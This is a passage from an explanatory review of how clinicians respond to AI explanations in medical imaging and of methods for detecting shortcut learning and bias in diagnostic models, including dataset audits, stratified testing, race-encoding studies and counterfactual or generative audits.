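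Ud Din and colleagues also discuss two experiments outside their main set. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, some with incorrect AI suggestions. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less reliant on the incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result concerns how people respond to them, not how well any software explains a model. In the other experiment, which tracked eye movements, physicians paid no more attention to the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

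### Fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Unlike a heat map, a written rationale can give reasons for a diagnosis. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the effect of such rationales on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians who were looking at photographs of skin. An image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a separate vision-language model, then wrote reasons for it, so the rationales could not be first-hand reports of how the classifier reached its answer. Other participants saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or only the prediction and the classifier's confidence.

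The lay people had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, two of which the AI got wrong. The table shows by how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw the AI's answer.

| What they saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 |

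The written rationales made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, even rationales that dermatologists had scored as poor persuaded people more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images did.

The rationales for wrong answers rarely contained made-up clinical signs. More often, they cited real diagnostic criteria that the mole met only partly or unclearly. The classifier called one unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and the rationale cited its mismatched halves. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, so a lay person comparing the text with the photograph could easily have found the rationale convincing.

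The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph without a list of options. Working alone, they gave the right first answer only 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians who read written rationales resisted the AI's errors. But physicians who are rarely right on their own have little accuracy to lose when the AI is wrong, so this is weaker evidence of resistance than it sounds.

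HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians in the study did best when they saw only the prediction, without a rationale. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* notes that *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title on August 4, 2026.

Radiologists in another trial did better with written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists the same 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without GPT-4. The others received its output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

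The radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more accurate than those shown a single diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those shown a ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. The table shows how often the radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis as their own when both it and its explanation were wrong.

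| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

Radiologists were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw almost no explanation. Some of the gain in accuracy must therefore have another source, and one possible reason is that GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, though those cases also left less room for one. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

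The rates in the last column are based on very few cases. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the 20 cases correctly when it gave step-by-step reasoning, so radiologists in that group saw only four wrong diagnoses. Some of the cases it got wrong also differed between formats.

Spitzer and colleagues also found that radiologists' willingness to follow a diagnosis depended much more on whether the diagnosis was right than on whether the explanation was. The radiologists seem to have compared GPT-4's answer with their own reading of the case and paid less attention to its explanation. This is a sensible way to catch a wrong answer, but it would not reveal that a right answer had come from a shortcut.

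### Where explanations helped

Clinicians can also do harm by ignoring good advice, and explanations may reduce that. In a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*, 50 radiologists and 75 less specialized participants looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans without AI, with predictions alone and with predictions marked on the scan. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that rejecting correct advice reduced the participants' accuracy more overall than following wrong advice did. The AI was right on 80% of scans, so they also had more opportunities to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

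In the preprint *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, participants came from ten countries. Seeing a correct AI prediction with a marked scan multiplied their odds of a right answer by 1.84 compared with having no AI. Someone who was right 80% of the time alone would then be right about 88% of the time. The 1.84 figure combines the effects of the prediction and the markings, so it doesn't show how much the explanation itself contributed. Participants rated marked scans as slightly more useful than predictions alone.

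Explanations may help most when the reader lacks specialist training. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared 106 radiologists with 117 internal medicine and emergency physicians. According to Nagendran and colleagues' summary, explanations improved the accuracy of the physicians who were not radiologists. The radiologists were already right on most cases, so they had less room to improve. The benefit came from correct advice, as the title specifies. Doctors who need the explanation to read the X-ray are also less able to notice when it is wrong.

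Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits for explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. In one study, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the AI. Explanations clearly improved safety only in these two studies.

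Both studies were small. The review's strongest evidence for this type of explanation is an experiment in which 118 people preferred edited images to ordinary heat maps. The edited images showed what would have changed the model's answer. The participants were not medical experts, and the experiment mainly measured trust, understanding and satisfaction.

### Changing when clinicians see the answer

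A hospital could change when clinicians see the AI's answer instead of improving the explanation. In half of the dermatology study's conditions, participants had to make their own diagnosis first, and in the other half they saw the AI's answer from the start. When the AI was wrong, both physicians and lay people did worse if they had seen its answer first. A doctor who has already made a diagnosis may more easily notice when the AI's answer differs from hers, but if the answers match, she has no new reason to ask how the model reached its own.

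Another option is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, and saw the model's scores without explanations. The researchers had singled out some conditions as likely to mislead, and the model got nearly all of these wrong. On these conditions, treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% with it.

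For other clinicians, the software replaced these predictions with the message "the model defers to you". This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians left more diseases untreated than they did with no AI. Perhaps they took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this.

The researchers had also used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A hospital would instead need software that could recognize likely mistakes in advance. A model that relies on a shortcut may be confidently wrong, so withholding its least certain predictions could miss the mistake.

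### Laws that rely on the clinician's review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on it. The exemption does not cover programs that analyze medical images, such as the portable-scanner model. A program that reads a written case history and suggests a diagnosis could qualify.

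The condition works as intended only if the software presents the real basis for its answer. If the software suggests pneumonia and lists fever, cough and a raised white cell count, the doctor can check all three against the patient's record. But if the answer actually came from a colleague's suggestion in the notes, her review will not uncover that.

Malcom and Smith note that the Food and Drug Administration has also called on developers to make the logic of AI models transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. The 2023 trial tested this kind of safeguard, and the safeguard failed even though the heat maps pointed to the problem. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that no evidence supports the assumption that providing any form of explanation improves safety.

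The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware that they may rely on a system too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Such awareness might have helped the many clinicians in the Michigan trial who did not know that a model could be biased. But a doctor can't tell from a general warning which answers to doubt, and in the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, a warning without an explanation did not lower people's median rating of the faulty model.

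## Which tests on datasets and patient groups expose a shortcut?

A clinician judges one case at a time, but a model's developer has thousands of labeled images and can look for shortcuts in the data, and later in the model's results for different groups of patients. These tests don't use the model's explanation, so they don't depend on whether it is faithful.

### Auditing the data before training

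A feature can become a shortcut only if it helps predict the label and a network can detect it in the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) measures both properties for every attribute recorded with a dataset, such as the hospital, the year or the patient's age. It uses G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built by extending the image-only *Data AUDIT* (2023).

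*Utility* is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

utility = I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where A is the attribute, Y is the label and H is entropy. In the portable-scanner example, the uncertainty about pneumonia is 0.69 before anyone knows which scanner took the film and 0.50 afterwards, so the utility is 0.19. G-AUDIT rescales the figure so that 1 means the attribute settles the label, which would make it about 0.28.

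*Detectability* measures how well a network can read the attribute from the image. The software divides the images into several parts, trains a network on all but one to predict the attribute, and tests it on the remaining one. It repeats this until every image has a prediction. If most sick patients came from one scanner, a network might guess the scanner by recognizing the disease. To prevent this, the software can train separate networks on the sick and the healthy patients.

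Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with the label "malignant" or "benign".

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

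An image's original height can reveal the camera or clinic it came from, although it has nothing to do with cancer. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the test, but the networks could still detect the original height. Skin color was moderately detectable but had no utility, so a model would gain nothing by using it to predict malignancy in this dataset. A model could still be less accurate on dark skin for other reasons, such as too few training examples.

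If the attribute and the label were both yes-or-no and evenly split, a utility of 0.05 would mean that they matched about 63% of the time. To find out how much damage a link of that strength could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an obvious mark to the images and varied how often it agreed with the diagnosis. They trained a model on each version, then tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. At the utility they had measured for year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. That is close to a worst case, because the mark was easier to detect than the traces of a camera and the correlation would completely reverse at few hospitals.

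The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, published in August 2026, gives an example from Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, in which a dataset combines images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often puts a ruler beside the lesion. A model can learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer, but both clues are missing when a patient photographs a mole with a phone.

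G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In a set of medical notes that researchers had labeled for stigmatizing language, clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as an unrecorded temperature. A missing value can reflect how a hospital orders tests, so a model that predicts death from these records could use it as a shortcut.

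An attribute can have high utility and detectability without being a shortcut. Age predicts skin cancer partly because older people get it more often, and a genuine sign of disease would score highly on both measures. As Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge, someone with medical knowledge has to decide which attributes a model may use.

A cruder test is to remove the disease from the images and check whether a network can still predict the label. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* describes a public dataset in which a model could classify the tumors accurately with no information about the tumor itself, a problem that other papers using the dataset had missed. The study attributes this to how radiologists chose which slices of each scan to include.

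### Shortcut detectives for COVID-19 films

G-AUDIT needs a recorded value for each attribute, and few hospitals record how sharp an X-ray is. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) instead trained networks to recognize differences in sharpness or contrast. These vary with the equipment and the software that processes the film, and unlike a printed letter, they can't be cropped out.

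Researchers randomly divided 46,894 chest X-rays with no abnormal findings into two groups and altered the sharpness of one group. They then trained a network to tell the groups apart. Because the X-rays showed no disease and the division was random, the alteration was the only consistent difference. They trained a separate network in the same way using changes in image contrast.

The researchers called a network a "certified detective" only after it passed two tests. In one, it scored films of infected and uninfected patients from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where both groups came from the same hospitals and months. The AUC had to be close to 0.5, to show that the network was not reacting to COVID-19 itself. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.56 across five network designs. In the other test, the researchers added the alteration to the films of only one group, and every network separated the groups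 perfectly.

The certified networks could now test other datasets. If a network that responds only to sharpness can separate infected from uninfected patients, sharpness predicts the label. An AUC far below 0.5 is as suspicious as one far above it, since it means the difference in sharpness between the two groups is reversed.

| COVID-19 dataset | AUC from sharpness | AUC from contrast |
|---|---|---|
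| COVIDx, public, assembled by computer scientists | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Valencia region, 11 hospitals | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, public, many institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |

COVIDx clearly contained both shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the other three datasets, which medical professionals had curated, contained neither. That conclusion is slightly too generous by their own criterion, which is an AUC significantly different from 0.5, because the confidence intervals for the AUCs of 0.56 in Valencia and 0.45 in MIDRC exclude 0.5. These links are weak, though, and about as large as the deviations the researchers accepted in the first exam.

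The contrast network could also tell real films from realistic software-generated ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.05). A developer who added generated films for only one diagnosis would therefore create a shortcut.

### How one AUC hides a failing group

A dataset audit that finds no problems covers only the attributes the developer tested, so the trained model needs testing too. The usual method is to stratify, or calculate the model's performance separately for different groups of patients.

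Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax, 800 of whom already have a chest drain. Another 1,000 patients have no pneumothorax, but 50 of them have a drain for another reason. The model being tested has learned only to detect drains.

| Patients with a pneumothorax | Found by the model | AUC against all 1,000 without one | AUC against those with the same drain status |
|---|---|---|---|
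| 800 with a drain | 800 | 0.975 | 0.50 |
| 200 without a drain | 0 | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 0.875 | – |

The overall AUC of 0.875 is the average of 0.975 and 0.475, weighted by the number of patients in each group. The model can therefore fail completely on a small group, here the untreated patients, without lowering the overall figure much.

The choice of comparison patients also matters. The model seems excellent for treated patients when they are compared with everyone without a pneumothorax. The last column compares each group only with patients who have the same drain status, and there the model does no better than chance for either group. Badgeley and colleagues applied the same principle when they matched hip films.

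The performance of real models also differs widely between groups. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, cites studies in which the share of sick patients that chest X-ray models detected differed between racial groups by more than 28 percentage points. Such a gap can have causes other than a shortcut. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the groups in a test set often differ in age and in how common each disease is. In one of their two datasets, 27% of the films from White patients showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of those from Black patients, who were also about five years younger on average.

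Glocker and colleagues drew new test sets from the original films, choosing some more than once, so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease. This removed part of the difference in error rates between groups. A difference that remains after such a correction is better evidence of a problem in the model, though it could still come from poorer labels or a lack of training examples.

Stratifying requires only the model's answers and some facts about the patients, so a hospital can do it with a commercial vision-language model whose training data the company keeps secret. A dataset audit is impossible in that case because the hospital can't see the data.

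### When an external test passes the wrong model

Developers usually test a model on patients from another hospital after it has done well on patients from the original one. Zhang and colleagues did this with two COVID-19 models, one trained on COVIDx and the other on the Henry Ford images.

| Training data | AUC, same source | AUC, Wisconsin | AUC, Valencia | AUC, MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
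| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who compared only the internal scores would have picked the worse model. At all three external sources, the COVIDx model lost most of its advantage over guessing, a larger drop than DeGrave and colleagues had found with their networks. Sharpness and contrast probably explain some of the drop, but COVIDx may also contain other differences between infected and uninfected patients.

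An external test shows whether a model performs as well at a different hospital. A drop in performance can have causes other than a shortcut, such as milder cases or different labeling standards. A model that relies on a shortcut can also pass the test if the shortcut still works at the new hospital. The portable-scanner model, for example, would pass wherever the sickest patients get portable films.

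A developer can make the test stricter by choosing patients at the second hospital so that the suspected feature is unrelated to the disease. If portable films were equally common among the sick and the healthy, the scanner rule would have an AUC of 0.50, as it did at the hospital where staff tossed a coin. This works only for features the developer already suspects.

### Can a network recognize race, and does it use it?

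Some features are recognizable in scans from almost any hospital. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. Across three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 when networks were tested on the collection they were trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 when they were tested on the other two.

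The researchers could not find out how the networks recognized race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. In most cases, the networks performed nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They even recognized race in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

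If a diagnostic model used race as a shortcut, covering part of the film would not stop it, and an external test might miss it, as with sex in the COVID-19 films. Heart ultrasound may be different. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions transferred poorly.

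Gichoya and colleagues show that networks can learn to recognize race. They also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, but their experiments did not show that a diagnostic model bases its answers on race.

Researchers often test the diagnostic model itself by replacing its last layer with a new one and training only that layer to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the earlier layers *encode* race, meaning that their output contains information about it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images encoded age, race and sex.

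Glocker and colleagues explain why this test can't show whether a model uses the information. Suppose the frozen layers pass on two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The diagnostic layer adds them to get a disease score, and a new layer uses their difference to identify the patient's sex. Both layers need both numbers, but the sum can be unrelated to the difference. In that case, the model encodes sex without using it for the diagnosis. If the two tasks depended on the same combination of x₁ and x₂, the disease score would also carry information about sex, and the concern would be justified.

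### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

A researcher can test whether a model uses an attribute by changing how strongly the model encodes it and seeing whether the diagnoses change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this mainly with age. Age is a hard case because it is a real risk factor for many diseases, so a model may have good reason to use it.

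They began with a network that detects effusion, or fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. The procedure had four steps:

1. They added a second output that predicted the patient's age from the same internal layers. During training, they multiplied the corrections from this output by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushed the network to encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushed it to discard the information. With 25 factors and five training runs for each, they obtained 125 models.
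2. They froze each model and trained a new layer to predict age. The average error showed how strongly the model encoded age. It could range from about 6.4 years, the error of a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, the error from guessing the average age every time.
3. They measured how the model's error rates changed with age. For patients with effusion, they fitted a curve to the chance that the model found it, and for patients without effusion, a curve to the chance of a false alarm. The average steepness of the two curves is called *separation*, and it is 0 if neither rate rises or falls with age. A separation of *s* changes the odds by a factor of about e¹⁰ˢ per decade of age, so 0.01 means roughly 10%.
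4. They calculated the rank correlation between the age error and the separation across the models. If models that encode age less are also fairer, the correlation is negative, and Brown and colleagues take this as the sign of a shortcut.

To check that the method worked, they also made the shortcut more or less tempting by removing some patients from the training data.

| Training data | Age gap, patients with and without effusion | AUC for effusion | Correlation |
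|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.883 | 0.12, not significant |

The correlation was strongest where the researchers had created the largest age gap and disappeared where they had removed the gap. The AUC was slightly higher with the biased data, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the model with the strongest shortcut.

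A comparison by Brown and colleagues is especially useful for separating whether a model encodes age from whether it uses age. The models encoded age about equally, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, but the average disparity per decade of age was 1.6% for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

The method also detected a race-based shortcut in a model that diagnoses enlarged hearts. Here the correlation was positive, at 0.47, because the researchers measured how strongly the model encoded race by AUC, which rises with stronger encoding. Some of the alternative models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

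In a test of a skin model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognizing acne in older patients, but the correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Their evidence is thin, since the correlation is close to the −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The test didn't detect a shortcut for acne, but it doesn't rule one out.

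The added output must change the encoding over a wide range, or the correlation means little. The procedure also needs enough patients of every age or race to measure error rates reliably. The result indicates whether a shortcut exists but not how much harm it does. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut more narrowly than most researchers, as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without improving its performance much. The test would therefore miss a shortcut that caused the same errors in every group.

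### What do current X-ray models use?

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared 24 patient attributes. They ran 230,697 chest X-rays from one Boston hospital through six pretrained networks and trained simple classifiers on the outputs to detect ten findings. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the output that predicted that attribute, retrained the classifiers and recorded how much their AUC fell.

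| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race, Black or White | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded sex most strongly, but the classifiers hardly used it. They used heart failure most, although it was harder to detect from the film and its effect was still small. Heart failure changes the heart and lungs, so using it may be legitimate. How strongly an attribute was linked to a finding in the hospital's own records explained about half of the variation in how much the classifiers used it. Kim and colleagues suggest that hospitals first check the attributes with the strongest links, which requires only a table of counts.

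The results do not necessarily contradict the race shortcut that Brown and colleagues found, because Kim and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy, and an attribute can affect which patients a model gets wrong without making it more accurate overall. They also subtracted only linear traces, and a small neural network could still identify race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91. When they used a nonlinear method on five attributes, the order of importance stayed the same. However, their pretrained networks were frozen, and a network that adjusts all its layers while learning a diagnosis has more opportunity to develop a shortcut.

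### Which tests do researchers run?

Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analyzed 37 in detail. The effect is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. The review sorts detection methods into those that examine the model, those that examine the data, and those based on uncertainty or bias. Most machine-learning studies in medical imaging, however, neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

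Software now makes it easier to run many tests together, but some of the tests are unreliable. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 detection methods in one package. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the methods raised an alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree eliminated the false alarms. On real chest X-rays, between five and eight of 13 methods flagged the patient's sex, but when the three faulty methods were excluded, only two to five of the remaining ten did. Many of these methods measure whether a model encodes a feature, which doesn't prove that the model uses it, so even an alarm that several methods agree on is only a reason to test for use.

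### Attributes that nobody recorded

Stratifying patients by scanner requires a record of which scanner took each film. Drenkow and colleagues say that their audit would have automatically found the chest drains and printed marks that earlier researchers discovered by hand. That is true only if the dataset already lists which films contain them. A recorded attribute can sometimes substitute for a missing one, as image size did for the camera, but this is not reliable.

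Existing records are often poor. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, checked the data stored with 22,274 X-rays. The field that describes the image gave the direction of view for only 56.5% of them, and in 2.9% of those cases it would have labeled a side view as frontal.

Their software, AutoQC, reads such attributes from the image instead. But the networks that do this can also learn shortcuts. Selby and colleagues trained a network on ordinary films to identify the type of frontal view, and its accuracy fell when they erased the printed text.

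Other software tries to find groups that nobody has labelled by clustering images that the network represents similarly and looking for clusters with many errors. But a shortcut produces errors only where it conflicts with the diagnosis. If every patient with a pneumothorax in the test data has a chest drain, no grouping of the films can show how the model would classify a pneumothorax patient without one.

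## Which experiments on the input and the network show what a model relies on?

If every pneumothorax patient in the test data has a chest drain, an experimenter can create the missing case by editing the drain out of an X-ray. Such a counterfactual edit is the most direct test of reliance because the experimenter controls what changes, whereas real patients with and without drains also differ in how ill they are and how long they have been in hospital. A useful test edits the suspected shortcut and the sign of disease separately, then compares how much each edit changes the model's output.

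### One hundred portable films

Suppose the portable-scanner model diagnoses pneumonia in 100 films, all of which carry the word PORTABLE and show an opacity. Every rationale cites the opacity, and none mentions the scanner. An experimenter makes two copies of each film, erases the word from one, paints out the opacity in the other, and runs the model on both.

| Edit | Answer changes to "no pneumonia" | Answer stays "pneumonia" |
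|---|---|---|
| Erase the word | 60 | 40 |
| Paint out the opacity | 10 | 90 |

If erasing the word changed nothing else in the film, 60 of the diagnoses depended on the word, and the rationales for those films didn't mention it. The rationales also cite the opacity whether or not it affected the diagnosis, so a doctor couldn't use them to identify the ten films in which it did.

The model may still have used the opacity in the other 90 films. Suppose it adds up evidence in log-odds, starting at −2 and adding 3 for the word and 1 for the opacity. The total is 2, a probability of 88%. Without the word, the total is −1, or 27%, and the answer changes. Without the opacity, it is 1, or 73%, and the answer stays "pneumonia" although the opacity had raised the score. Experimenters who can see the model's probabilities should therefore compare those too.

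For between 30 and 40 films, the model's answer stays the same after either edit alone. The exact number depends on how many of the ten films whose answer changed when the opacity was removed also changed when the word was removed. In some of the unchanged films, the word and the opacity may each have been enough to produce the answer, which the experimenter can check by removing both. If the model still answers "pneumonia", it is using something else, perhaps the doctor's request or another trace of the scanner.

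The new rationales are also worth reading. If the rationale changes to clear lungs once the word is removed, although the opacity is still there, the word affected the model's description of the film as well as its diagnosis. The experimenter should also add the word to clinic films that the model classified as healthy, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their tags to calculate the spurious score.

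### Why an unrelated edit is needed

Erasing a word leaves a flat patch, and painting out an opacity can leave an area unlike any real lung, so the model may react to the damage instead of the missing feature. To check this for the word, the experimenter erases a patch of the same size from an empty corner. If that changes 3 answers, damage is a poor explanation for the 60 that changed when the word was erased. If it changes 55, the original result is almost no evidence about the word. For the opacity, the experimenter paints a similar patch over healthy lung. Some models also vary their answers from one run to the next, so the experimenter should ask about the untouched films twice to see how many answers change without any edit.

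Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, show how much an edit can change the output of a model that has little reason to use the edited feature. They used a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, to add or remove pacemakers, chest drains and rulers. For each feature, they trained three classifiers, on data where the feature appeared in 100%, 75% and 50% of the sick patients' images. At 50%, the feature gave no information about the diagnosis. The table shows how much the edit changed the classifier's output on average, whether up or down, on a scale from 0 to 1.

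| Edited feature and diagnosis | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The edits had more effect on classifiers that had more reason to use the feature, which is good evidence that the method works. But someone who tested only the balanced pacemaker classifier might have mistaken its 0.12 change for evidence of a shortcut. The direction of the changes helps tell a shortcut from a mere disturbance of the image. In patients with a pacemaker, removing it shifted the most biased classifier's output by an average of 0.40, but the balanced classifier's by only 0.01. The balanced classifier's increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, as they would if the edit had only disturbed the image.

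A generator can also learn the correlation that the experimenter wants to test. If most pacemaker patients in its training data have enlarged hearts, it may shrink the heart while removing the pacemaker. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues confined the changes to a small region and used only images of sick patients to train the network that guided the edits. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes a method that does not use a generative model and so avoids the randomness of training and sampling one.

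### Letting software look for the shortcut

All these edits require investigators to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. A generative audit does not, because software changes an image in whatever way raises or lowers the classifier's score, and physicians then name what changed.

*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. Two came from smartphone apps for the public. For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. The training penalized unrealistic images, classifier scores that missed the target and changes the generator could not undo. The researchers compared the two redrawn versions with each other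 rather than with the original, so a flaw the generator added to every image would appear in both.

In the preprint *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, two dermatologists examined the pairs without knowing which version was which. They described the differences in their own words, and the team later grouped these descriptions into a list. They most often noted darker pigment in the lesion, a sign dermatologists also use. But they also noted differences in the surrounding skin, such as its texture, hair, brown spots and pinkness. The team found no dermatological literature that established these as signs doctors commonly use.

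DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, rated them as more malignant. To confirm this with a counterfactual edit, the researchers used a formula to shift only the color of 20,260 real photographs. The classifiers' outputs moved in the directions that the audit's generated images had suggested, by up to 0.17 for DeepDerm. No technique could change most of the other features this cleanly.

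The dermatologists' counts do not measure how strongly a classifier relies on a feature. Dermatologists can easily report an obvious change in pigment even if it barely affects the classifier's score, and they might miss a faint change in texture that affects it a lot.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to show one change to an image at a time. Software turns each of the many internal settings of their generator, StylEx, up and down and keeps those that most affect the classifier's output. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then looks at the resulting images.

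One of their classifiers predicted low hemoglobin, the mark of anemia, from photographs of the eye, and its score rose when the generator added thicker eyeliner. Anemia is common in women of reproductive age, and eyeliner also raised the classifier's estimate that the patient was female. The panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a proxy for sex and age. On chest X-rays, changing the exposure changed the score for "abnormal". The panel's explanation, similar to the portable-scanner example, was that bedside films vary more in exposure and come from sicker patients.

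These explanations are guesses about why the feature predicts the label. For a classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays, the panel linked collarbone height to portable films and expected it to affect the score in one direction. The effect was the opposite, and the panel then suggested that the training data had an unusual mix of patients. If the panel can explain either result, its explanation needs a separate test. Lang and colleagues present such interpretations as hypotheses and report that experts could not describe some of the changes.

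### When the generator changes too much

In the dermatology audit, the generated image versions that a classifier rated malignant often had darker surrounding skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or to lighting, because a generator may change both together. A physician may also attribute a change in the score to an obvious difference between versions when a subtler one caused it.

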